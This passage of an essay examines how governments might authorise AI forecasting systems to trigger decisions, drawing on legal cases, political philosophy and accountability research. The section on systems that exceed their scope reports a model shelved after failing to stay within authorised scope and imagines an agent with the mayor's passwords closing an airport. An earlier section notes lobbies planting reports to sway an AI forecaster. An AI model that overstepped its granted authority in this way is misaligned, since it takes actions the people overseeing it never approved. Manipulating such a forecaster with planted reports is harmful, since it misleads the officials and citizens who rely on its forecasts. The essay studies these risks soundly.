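The government would lose the traders' incentive to correct mistakes. If a market priced welfare at 62 with the tariff cut, 60 without it and 65 overall, the prices would be inconsistent, because the overall figure must lie between the other two. Traders would profit from the inconsistency until it disappeared. Language models often give inconsistent probabilities too, as Lee and colleagues note. For instance, their probabilities that a candidate will lose by April and that he will lose later may not add up to their probability that he will lose at all. Software can check for such errors, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and nobody would profit from correcting them.

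Replacing the market with an AI system would also change how a lobby could manipulate the forecast. Instead of placing bets, it could publish dozens of reports for the system to find, and no one on the other side would profit by exposing them. Citizens who disagreed with the official forecast could only complain, because they could no longer bet against it as they could in a market.

The system might also get worse if a government replaced its markets with AI forecasters to save money, because developers widely use market data to train and test these forecasters, and it is one of the best sources they have. It would be better to let AI systems trade in the markets alongside people. Their low cost would help with obscure proposals, and anyone who spotted a mistake could still profit by correcting it.

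### Sanctions and pre-emptive strikes

Besides accurate forecasts, the flood trigger in Bangladesh had other advantages that most political decisions lack. Floods happen often enough for people to test a threshold against past years, and to run experiments. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal that compared cash within days of a flood with the same help months later. Hardly anyone disputes the goal of keeping poor families fed. A false alarm does little harm, because money still helps a poor household in a dry year. The forecast also doesn't affect whether the flood happens.

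Sanctions lack most of these advantages. Countries do use automatic sanctions, but these normally start only after a country has acted. A 1994 American law required sanctions on any country, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that tested a nuclear device. India and Pakistan both tested devices in May 1998 despite the law, and the United States imposed the sanctions. Within months Congress began to loosen them, starting with help for American farmers who wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan. Legislators agreed less about the law's goal once the sanctions cost their own voters money.

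Replacing the act with a forecast would make matters worse. Say that a government would gain 10 from invading its neighbour and lose 15 from sanctions:

| When sanctions start | If it invades | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| After an invasion | 10 − 15 = −5 | 0 |
| When the forecast of an invasion passes 60% | 10 − 15 = −5 | −15 |

The government does better to hold back under the first rule, but under the second it does better to invade once the forecast has passed 60%, because it suffers the sanctions either way. The sanctioning countries could promise to lift the sanctions if the forecast fell, but that would give the government good reason to hide its preparations and wait. The government might also stage false alarms until its opponents tired of the cost and gave up the rule.

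A pre-emptive strike is the action least suited to being triggered by a forecast. For example, a rival might prepare to attack in one month out of every 1,000, and a warning system might detect 95% of those months but also give a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 1,000 months, the system would give about eleven alarms, and only about one would be real. If each alarm triggered a strike, more than nine strikes in ten would hit a country that was not about to attack.

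A calibrated system would allow for this and report a probability of about 9%, so a government could set the trigger at 90% and avoid most of the false alarms. But the government would have to know that attacks followed about 90% of the system's 90% forecasts, and no country has experienced enough attempted surprise attacks to check. Even a system that detects attacks already under way can be wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, after it apparently mistook sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. A rule that triggered action automatically would have acted on the warning unless someone had written reasons for doubting it into the rule.

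A foreign ministry could still copy the first stage of the Bangladesh plan. When the forecast probability of a coup passes 20%, staff could quietly update the ministry's list of its citizens in the country, check which airlines could fly them out and brief the minister the same day. A false alarm would waste a few hours' work, and the minister would still decide herself whether to send the mediator.

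## Who can authorise a system to act, and on what terms

Somebody has to approve a trigger before it can act, and good results don't make up for a lack of approval. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives the example of an assistant who orders office furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged even if he would have ordered the same furniture later, because the decision was his to make.

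The employer would have no such complaint if the assistant found the office on fire and called the fire brigade. Slater allows for this because some duties come with the job. Publishing a flood warning also needs no special authority, because residents are still free to stay, but an evacuation order takes that choice away, so whoever issues it must have the right to do so.

### Landru and the one-off referendum

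Slater applies the point to a whole government. He imagines an AI called Landru, named after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. Landru gathers the public's wishes from surveys and social media, and nearly everyone thinks the laws it proposes are far better than the politicians' own. The politicians begin to copy its proposals. Years later, one politician departs from its advice, with bad results, and the angry public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all future policy.

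The story is a reply to the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who has proposed replacing elected parliaments with panels of about 300 citizens drawn by lot, each in charge of one area such as farming or tax. Guerrero thinks such panels would be harder for the rich to capture, follow public opinion more closely and govern better. Slater answers that if good results and responsiveness were all that mattered, the same argument would favour Landru. He thinks both schemes leave out authorisation.

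Slater values authorisation because he values autonomy. He borrows the philosopher Ben Colburn's account, in which people are autonomous if they decide for themselves what is valuable and are responsible for how their lives go. Slater thinks something similar is true of nations. A policy must result from the public's own choices, and citizens can't be responsible for a choice they know nothing about. He concludes that the public must have a regular say and be able to learn why the system prefers a policy to the alternatives. Not every voter has to follow the explanation, as long as some people can and will explain it to the rest. Landru could therefore draft a law for voters to approve, much as a citizens' assembly in Ireland prepared the question for the country's referendum on abortion.

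On this view, the referendum that put Landru in charge was not enough. In a second version of Slater's office example, the employer tells the assistant to take important decisions for him. The assistant then does him no wrong, but the employer may still feel that something is missing, because he no longer makes those decisions himself. Similarly, nobody usurped the power of the people who voted for Landru, but they have stopped governing themselves.

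Citizens who didn't vote for Landru have a stronger complaint. Suppose Landru won 55% of the vote on a turnout of 70%, so 38.5% of the electorate supported it. If half of the electorate has died and been replaced thirty years later, the surviving supporters make up only about 19%. The rest voted against it, stayed at home or were too young to vote, and the referendum left them nothing to decide. Defenders of the referendum could reply that nobody alive voted for the American constitution either, but that constitution leaves most decisions to later voters and can be amended.

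Slater doesn't say how often people would have to vote, only that their say must be more than occasional. An election every four years on whether to keep Landru would come much closer to what we expect of ordinary governments, because voters don't approve each law that their representatives pass. But the vote would give people control only if they kept a workable alternative to Landru. Voters who remove an ordinary governing party can elect another, whereas a country that had abolished its politicians might vote Landru out and have nobody who knew how to write a budget.

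His demand for explanations is easier to meet for a trigger than for Landru. People wrote the trigger's rule and can defend it even if nobody can explain the forecast that sets it off, whereas Landru would supply both the policy and the reasons for it.

### What each authoriser can grant

Most public bodies hold their powers on behalf of somebody else. John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature can't transfer its power to make laws, because the power came from the people and only they can place it elsewhere. Taken strictly, this would forbid much of modern government, since parliaments routinely let ministries and agencies write detailed rules. But a parliament that lets an agency use a power within limits, and can take it back, hasn't given the power away. A forecasting system could receive the same kind of limited permission.

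| Authoriser | What it can grant | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Approval of a rule or a constitutional change | They can't vote on each use of the rule |
| Legislature | A law requiring an official to act when a forecast passes a threshold | It can't grant powers that it doesn't have |
| Minister | Use of a system within her own legal powers | She must exercise some powers personally |
| Court | An order in a case before it | It can't set up a general programme |
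| International body | Automatic use of its own money and staff | It has only the powers that states gave it |

It can be hard to tell which decisions a minister may delegate. British law normally lets officials act in a minister's name, because no minister could personally make the thousands of decisions a ministry handles. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention without trial in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had approved his detention, and the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. A minister who has to consider a decision personally presumably can't delegate it to software either.

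Courts mostly decide whether an authorisation given by someone else is lawful. A judge can authorise some actions directly, such as a police search, but an American warrant must describe the particular place to be searched. An American judge therefore couldn't authorise a system to order a search of any house whose risk score passed 90%.

International bodies have the same problem as ministers, because their powers are also granted by others. The UN could approve automatic flood payments in Bangladesh because it was spending its own emergency fund, but it couldn't have ordered anyone there to leave home. The Security Council has much greater powers and can impose sanctions that member states must apply, but under the UN Charter the Council itself must determine whether there is a threat to the peace. If it let a forecast of 60% trigger sanctions automatically, a member state could argue that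 the Council had given away a judgement that states had entrusted to it. The Council could reply that it made the judgement when it adopted the rule.

The company that makes or sells a system is missing from the table because it has no public authority to grant. It can license its software, guarantee that it will run, and advise on where to set the threshold, but none of this gives anyone the right to evacuate a town, just as a firm that sells police cars can't authorise an arrest. Nor can a system extend its own powers or pass them to another system, which matters because AI agents often split a task among other agents. If a council authorises one model to issue evacuation orders and that model passes the decision to a second, nobody has authorised the second model to make it.

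### Automatic cuts in *Bowsher v. Synar*

In 1985 the US Congress authorised a trigger much larger than any flood scheme. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, shrinking to zero by the end. If the estimated deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, the Act required cuts across the board, half from defence and half from other programmes, with a few exemptions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) sets out the procedure:

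1. The President's budget office and Congress's budget office each estimated the coming year's deficit and the cuts it would require.
2. They reported jointly to the Comptroller General, the head of the government's audit office, who reviewed their figures and issued his own.
3. The President had to order exactly the cuts that the Comptroller General specified.
4. Congress had a period in which to pass savings of its own. If it didn't, the cuts took effect.

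Small differences in the forecast could matter a great deal. If the maximum were $100 billion and the margin $10 billion, an estimate of $108 billion would lead to no cuts, but one of $114 billion would lead to cuts of $14 billion.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. A public employees' union sued too, because its members had lost a cost-of-living increase. In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role because he was carrying out the law, which is a job for the executive, while Congress could remove him on grounds as broad as "inefficiency". Congress has no power to execute the laws, so it couldn't grant that power to an officer under its control. The Court did not object to letting a forecast trigger cuts.

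The lower court also rejected the wider complaint that Congress had delegated too much, finding that the Act gave enough guidance to whoever applied it. The Supreme Court did not decide that point. The case therefore gives some support to triggers of this kind, as long as the right person operates them.

Justice Byron White dissented. He pointed out that Congress could remove the Comptroller General only for specified reasons, and he thought Congress was unlikely to do so. The majority replied that the separation of powers can't depend on whether an officer is on good terms with Congress. The lower court had explained that an officer must fear and obey whoever can remove him, not whoever appointed him.

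The threat of dismissal doesn't affect software, but somebody can retrain it, change its instructions or replace it. If a supplier can do this overnight without asking the government, it has the kind of control that worried the court, even if the contract puts the government in charge. The ruling depends on the American constitution and would carry less weight in a parliamentary system, where the legislature can bring down the government anyway. But it still matters who controls the system after its appointment.

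The court rejected the defenders' argument that the Comptroller General's work was so mechanical that it hardly counted as executing the law, because he had to judge facts and interpret the Act before he could calculate anything. Replacing him with a model would not remove those judgements. A deficit forecast depends on assumptions about growth and interest rates, and on what counts as spending. If an official no longer makes these choices each year, the people who build the model make them in advance.

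Congress had expected a challenge and written a fallback into the Act. The two budget offices' report would go to a special committee, which had five days to put it to both houses as a resolution that nobody could amend. The cuts would then need a vote and the President's signature, so the forecast would only start the process instead of deciding the result. In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts and gave the final estimate to the President's budget office.

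### The letter in *Pintarich*

The Comptroller General had made decisions, and the dispute was over his right to make them. When a computer produces the result, it may be unclear whether anyone has made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia decided *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) on this question.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. On 8 December the office sent him a letter with the Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom. The letter agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it said included interest. This was about $318,000 less than the amount on his last statement. He paid it on time. The office later said the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest.

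The official in charge of the case, Mr Celantano, had typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The letter went out from another location before he had read it, and he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got in. He also wrongly believed that a senior colleague had to approve any waiver above $75,000. The law gave the power to the Commissioner, who had delegated it to the Deputy Commissioner, who had authorised Celantano to act in his name. Celantano therefore had the authority to grant the waiver, and the question in the case was whether anyone had used that power.

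All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that Pintarich's payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them, Accountants Daily reported, held that the office had not decided to waive the interest, because there had been no "mental process" of reaching a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions generally involve a mental process, but argued that people sometimes decide without explicit thought, or decide something they didn't intend. Courts have a rule for correcting accidental slips in their own decisions, which would make no sense if a slip could never be part of a decision. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

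The majority was reasonably concerned that if every letter from a government computer were binding, a typing error could cost the public a fortune. But Pintarich could not have known what Celantano was thinking, and the result leaves citizens to pay for the government's errors. It might also let an agency disown the outputs it regrets while enforcing the rest. The Tax Institute (2018) complained in a post that the legal argument over what counts as a decision was practically no help in running a modern tax system. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether the traditional doctrines are still fit for purpose.

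Suppose flood software issues an evacuation order while the mayor is asleep. If an order needs a mental process that night, residents may have no decision to obey or to challenge in court. The case doesn't quite support that conclusion, because Celantano never intended the waiver, while a council that adopts a trigger does intend the order to follow. But it would be unwise to leave judges to settle the matter after a flood. Australia's Migration Act closes the legal gap by letting the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treating the results as her own, even if she has never heard of the person concerned.

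### Albania's virtual minister

Albania seemed to go further in September 2025, when the prime minister, Edi Rama, chose an AI-generated "minister" called Diella to fight corruption. AP (2025) reported that Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama's supporters and critics could both take his choice to mean that a machine now held ministerial office.

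The President's decrees appointing the new government were more cautious than the announcement, making Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, Rama relied on this responsibility in parliament when he gave the avatar part of his speaking time.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul these parts of the decrees. They argued that the President had invented a new ministry and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provided for. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026).

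The court published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, Diella has no legal personality, can't act independently and was never appointed to the cabinet. It is a platform that helps process data on public contracts. The court added that using a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official named in law remains responsible for its use. So Rama had held the powers all along, and calling the software a minister did not add to them.

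Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They said that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the government couldn't defend the title by calling it a matter of image. They have a point. The public may reasonably believe what the government says about who is in charge, so if the title has no legal effect, it may mainly mislead them.

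The ruling is a limited precedent. The court did not examine the merits, because it found that the decrees concerned only the prime minister and that the 39 members had not shown any interference with their own powers. In *Bowsher*, by contrast, a union member who had lost a pay increase could bring the case. A company that lost a contract because of Diella's analysis might have a better claim than the members did, but no such case has reached the court.

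The judges still set conditions for other public uses of AI, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Officials need a clear legal basis, particularly if the results may affect people's rights. They must supervise the system, protect personal data, guard against algorithmic bias and be able to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with the data. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone beyond what the applicants asked.

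Tampering is a plausible risk. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that the state agency that developed Diella was under investigation over accusations of manipulating contracts. Its director and deputy director were under house arrest, though they had not been charged. Even if the accusations prove false, responsibility has to extend beyond whoever holds the title of minister, because the people who maintain a system that screens contracts could change which bids it flags without holding any of the minister's powers.

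### The terms of a valid grant

These cases suggest what a grant of power to a forecasting system should contain. Take the town that evacuates when the chance of a flood reaches 5%, and suppose that national law lets its council order evacuations. The council could adopt a rule like this:

| Term | What the council decides |
|---|---|
| Office-holder | The mayor. Every order counts in law as hers |
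| Scope | Evacuation of three riverside districts, at most three times a year |
| Threshold | A 5% chance of a flood within 24 hours, from a named version of the model |
| Expiry | After five years, or as soon as the supplier changes the model |
| Revocation | The mayor or the council can suspend the system at once |
| Review | Residents can challenge an order in court, and a hydrologist reports on every alarm and every missed flood |

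Naming the mayor avoids the confusion over Diella. Treating each order as hers prevents her from arguing later, as in *Pintarich*, that it was only a computer's output. She also needs the power to suspend the system, because it would be unfair to hold her to orders she couldn't stop.

The limit of three evacuations a year belongs in the scope because a threshold alone doesn't control the total cost. At 10 million each, three evacuations cost 30 million. Without the limit, if a fault made the model forecast a flood every week, the council would have authorised more than 500 million a year. A fourth evacuation would require the mayor's own decision. She might sometimes make it too late, but after three evacuations in one year there would be good reason to suspect the model.

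The threshold must specify a version of the model, because 5% from a new version may mean something different. If the old model was calibrated and its replacement gives 5% when the true chance is 2%, the town will evacuate much more often than the council intended, although nobody has changed the rule. Suppliers update their software often, so the council will need a quick way to test and approve new versions. Otherwise it will either lose its protection every few months or stop checking new versions.

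An expiry date gives the public the regular say that Slater wants, but it is hard to decide how long the grant should last. If the river has a one-in-five chance of flooding each year, there is a 33% chance of no flood in five years. The council would then have to decide on renewal without having seen the system handle a real flood. A longer grant would provide more evidence but would bind more people who had no part in approving it. The council could reduce the problem by using evidence from similar rivers and holding exercises.

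A council must also be able to revoke the system's authority in practice. If it dismisses its hydrologists and forgets how to organise an evacuation, it will be afraid to switch the system off, however clear its right to do so. It should therefore keep some staff who can do this work without the system, and have them practise every year. This reduces the savings from automation, but probably by little compared with the damage from a flood.

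People affected by an order should have the right to seek review, because a right that only politicians hold can fail, as it did in Albania. A court can rarely hear a case in the hours before a flood, so most reviews will come afterwards. The court can still award compensation for an unlawful order or require the council to change the rule. The council should also follow Congress in specifying what happens if a court strikes down the trigger. The obvious fallback is to send the forecast to the mayor, who then decides.

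### Systems that exceed their scope

Those who set legal limits on a power assume that whoever receives it will respect the limits. An official knows that she may lose her job or go to prison if she ignores them. These penalties can't deter software, so the limits protect people only if the software keeps to them.

Developers can't yet guarantee that a system will stay within its authorised scope. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model failed to do so reliably in internal tests. OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problem before release, but a government that bought such a model couldn't fix it by drafting a better law.

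The risk depends on how much the system can do. A conventional flood model can produce a wrong number but can't act on it, whereas an agent with a language model, a web browser and the mayor's passwords might decide to close the airport. A town could connect the flood forecast to a simple program that can only send a fixed evacuation message to telephones in three districts. The forecasting system then couldn't exceed its scope, even if it misread its instructions. Such restrictions are much harder to design for broad tasks like managing a budget or negotiating with another government, where the system needs many tools to be useful. For those tasks, the authority granted shouldn't go further than the technical controls can enforce.

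### Powers reserved to people

States say they will not hand certain powers to a machine on any terms. The clearest example is the use of nuclear weapons. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. These are statements of policy, which a later government could abandon.

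Most of the terms in the town's grant would be useless for a nuclear launch. The president couldn't suspend the system after the missiles had launched, no court could undo the result, and an expiry date would only help if people survived the first mistake.

One argument for automation even here is that it could deter a surprise attack. An enemy has more reason to launch one if it believes the attack would kill a country's leaders before they could respond, and an automatic response would remove that reason. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible in such a case, but by most accounts it left the final step to officers in a bunker.

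A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that in 1% of years a warning system gives a false alarm serious enough to seem to justify a launch. If the launch is automatic, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in fifty years is 39%. If an officer has to confirm each alarm and wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, the chance falls to 5%, which is still frighteningly high. The officer might also refuse to respond to a real attack, which weakens deterrence a little, though no enemy could rely on that refusal.

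A similar argument supports reserving other rare, hard-to-undo decisions, such as starting a war, for human judgement. Detention without trial is easier to reverse, but nobody can give the prisoner back the lost months, which is a good reason to require a minister's personal judgement. EU data protection law applies a weaker version of this idea by restricting fully automated decisions about individuals, with exceptions. An evacuation or an early cash payment doesn't need this protection, because people can go home again and a mistaken payment costs only money.

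Reserving the final decision for a person may not achieve much if a system supplies everything that person knows. A president with ten minutes to respond and a screen showing a 97% chance of attack can legally wait but has little basis for doing so. The 2022 American wording partly addresses this because it also covers the actions that inform the president. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, so both countries could comply with it while leaving the warning that prompts a launch entirely to software.

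## Who answers when a recommendation is followed or ignored

When a person makes the final decision, it is clear whom to question if the decision turns out badly. But that person may have only followed the software's recommendation, or may have rejected it for a good reason that nobody recorded. Asking who is responsible can also mean asking who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who should pay compensation or who has to explain what happened, and these may be different people.

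### Who has to explain, and to whom

Accountability mainly concerns the duty to explain. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences, such as a fine, a lost job or just humiliation on television. The forum doesn't have to impose these itself, since an auditor can expose waste and leave parliament to act. But if no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

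By this definition, a ministry that publishes its forecasts is transparent but not yet accountable, because no specific person or body has to examine them. Consulting the public beforehand doesn't make it accountable either, because accountability concerns what someone has already done.

Suppose the foreign minister's system gives a 20% chance of a coup in an allied state. She leaves the embassy staff's families there, and a coup traps them. At least four actors might have something to explain:

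| Actor | Forum | What it has to explain | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Parliament or an inquiry | Why she left the families there | Resignation |
| Ministry | Auditors and courts | Why it chose this system and how it tested it | Compensation, new procedures |
| Developer | The ministry and courts | How well the system worked and which faults were known | Damages, a lost contract |
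| Legislature | Voters | Why it funded the system and how it supervised its use | Lost seats |

The software isn't among those accountable for the decision. It can produce reasons on request, but the consequences of switching it off would fall on the ministry and the supplier, who would have to do without it.

The developer is the hardest of the four to hold to account. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes how software moves discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, whose work outsiders rarely examine. Many of them work for private companies that don't answer to voters. When American states automated their welfare systems, some contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain the systems' mistakes. The legislature is also the body that holds the minister to account, and if it voted for the system,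 it has less reason to look for faults in it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be blamed for what certain machines do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and the programmer wrote a sound program, but the vehicle's choice depended on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible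 for what they do.

The Cambridge handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that people can be responsible for harm even when they had no control at the moment it happened. If a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. Wood (2024) similarly argues that, for nearly all such weapons, some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them. The chapter concedes that there may still be a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

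This reply suits forecasting particularly well. A minister who relies on a 3% forecast knows from the number that the event may happen, and she accepts that risk, but not every other risk. If the supplier changed the model overnight and its forecasts for one region became far too low, she could hardly have known. But the supplier could have tested the new version, and the ministry could have insisted that it did, so someone will usually be accountable.

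Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the problem is too many responsible people. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents can still demand an answer, even if all he can honestly say is that he took every care. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all meet this test after an accident with a self-driving lorry. People can be answerable in this sense without being to blame. This idea fits politics well, because a minister may owe the trapped families an explanation even if her decision was sensible.

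Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but don't mind them. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we build bridges anyway. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. Their objection is fair, but it seems like a reason to write standards, for example on how many comparable forecasts a supplier must test before a ministry relies on the system. The gap in political decisions therefore looks smaller than Matthias feared, and the more likely problem is that people will blame the wrong person.

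### Blame for the nearest operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it can take the blame, which protects the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for part of the cooling system, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Their managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and made workers cut corners when testing valves, but the press blamed human error. Even the presidential commission, which found faults throughout the organisation, wrote that without human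 failures the accident would have been minor.

Elish also mentions the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had apparently been streaming a television show, so she bore some blame, but Elish argues that other people had at least as much control over how the car behaved.

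In government, the equivalent might be a duty officer who has five minutes at three in the morning to cancel an automatic evacuation. But Elish studied a few well-known accidents, so her work can't show how often the nearest operator takes the blame. An opposition party also has a reason to blame the minister instead, because it gains more by attacking a minister than by attacking a duty officer.

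### Four outcomes of a 20% forecast

Suppose the ministry has agreed to bring families home whenever the chance of a coup is 10% or more. The system gives 20% and recommends bringing them home. The minister can follow or ignore the advice, and the coup may or may not happen:

| | Coup | No coup |
|---|---|---|
| She brings the families home | They are safe and she gets the credit | Newspapers call it an expensive panic |
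| She leaves them there | They are trapped and an inquiry opens | Nobody asks about it |

The public will judge her mostly by whether there was a coup, but a fair review would look mainly at her decision. With a threshold of 10%, bringing the families home was right even if there was no coup that year, and leaving them there was wrong unless she had information that the system lacked.

A single outcome cannot show that the 20% forecast was mistaken. A parliamentary committee might think it equally likely that the right figure was 20% or 5%. After a quiet year, it should put the chance that 20% was right at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or 46%, only slightly below the 50% it started with. After a coup, it should put that chance at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. A coup is some evidence for the higher figure, but it still leaves a one-in-five chance that the forecast was too high. To learn more, the committee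 needs the system's record on similar questions.

A review should establish what the minister knew or could have found out in time, which threshold applied, and what reasons she recorded before the outcome. Suppose she wrote that the ambassador had confirmed the plotters' arrest that morning, and that she now put the chance of a coup at 4%. If different officers then seized power, she was unlucky rather than careless. But she was careless if her only recorded reason was that the forecast felt too high, even if no coup followed. The committee can also criticise the threshold. The ministry would need a very good explanation if it had been willing to leave families in place at a 40% risk.

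Careless decisions that end well are the hardest to catch. If a minister ignores three separate warnings for no good reason, each giving a 20% chance of a coup, there is still a 51% chance that no coup will happen. An inquiry that opens only after a disaster will miss most such decisions, so auditors should also examine a random sample of ignored warnings where the predicted event didn't happen.

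### Outcome bias

People reviewing a decision find it difficult to disregard the outcome. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in five studies, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They told students about decisions on medical treatment or money gambles and how each had turned out. In one case, a surgeon decided to perform a risky heart operation, and the patient either recovered or died. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good, although those who were asked said the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings.

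A committee usually knows less than the minister did, so a disaster is some evidence that she overlooked something. That is a good reason to open an inquiry, although the disaster is a poor basis for the verdict. Giving some reviewers the file without telling them what happened can reduce the bias that comes from knowing the outcome. This could work for routine flood warnings, but not for a famous coup, because the reviewers would already know how it ended.

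### Advice followed in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Although it did not use AI forecasting, Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an agency acts on faulty output. The software averaged people's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The agency then expected people like her to prove they had not hidden income, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

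As early as 2014, government lawyers advised that using averages in this way might be unlawful. Members of an appeals tribunal later cancelled individual debts on these grounds, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the decisions weren't published. The tribunal was a forum in Bovens's sense, but its decisions had little effect beyond each case.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A judge later said it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to summon witnesses, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The following year, a separate investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but only those still in the public service could be disciplined.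 Many explanations eventually came, but they were years late, and the largest consequences fell on taxpayers.

A similar failure with political forecasts could take even longer to uncover. The woman's payslips prove that her debt was wrong, but a family whose town lost its aid because of a forecast of a 20% chance of a coup has no document that could disprove it.

### Warnings not acted on in time in Valencia

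The floods around Valencia on 29 October 2024 killed about 230 people. The University of Valencia had cancelled classes the day before, and Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning on the morning of the floods, but the regional government did not send an alert to people's phones until after eight in the evening.

Ballester's *La jueza de la dana pide al TSJCV que investigue a Mazón* (2026) reports that Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the deaths, believes the storm (a *dana*, in Spanish) was forecast days ahead, as was its peak. The delay seems to have had little to do with the forecast. According to Ballester's *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (2026), a senior emergency official testified that people had argued about whether to tell residents to stay indoors, and about words that sounded too Catalan. A trigger with wording agreed in advance might have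 prevented both arguments.

Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, had maintained that the alert was a matter for technical staff. Elish would expect blame to move this way, towards the people nearest the system. But videos that stayed hidden for ten months showed her giving instructions about the message, and the judge said the videos flatly contradicted her account. The investigation has instead moved up the hierarchy.

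Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, are under investigation for reckless homicide. In February 2026 the judge asked the regional high court to investigate Carlos Mazón, who was president of the region at the time, because his seat in the regional parliament means she cannot investigate him herself. The court refused, as Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana prorroga la causa por las 230 víctimas* (2026) reported in March. By then about 500 people had given evidence.

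In October the judge said that deaths could have been avoided if Pradas and Argüeso had done their jobs (El Plural, *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*, 2026). *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) describes Mazón as having joined the case as a sort of potential suspect. These are an investigating judge's views, and no court has convicted anyone. The investigation now runs until April 2027, partly because the judge is waiting for deleted messages from Mazón's chief of staff (Barrionuevo, *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA*, 2026).

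### The forecaster's own liability at L'Aquila

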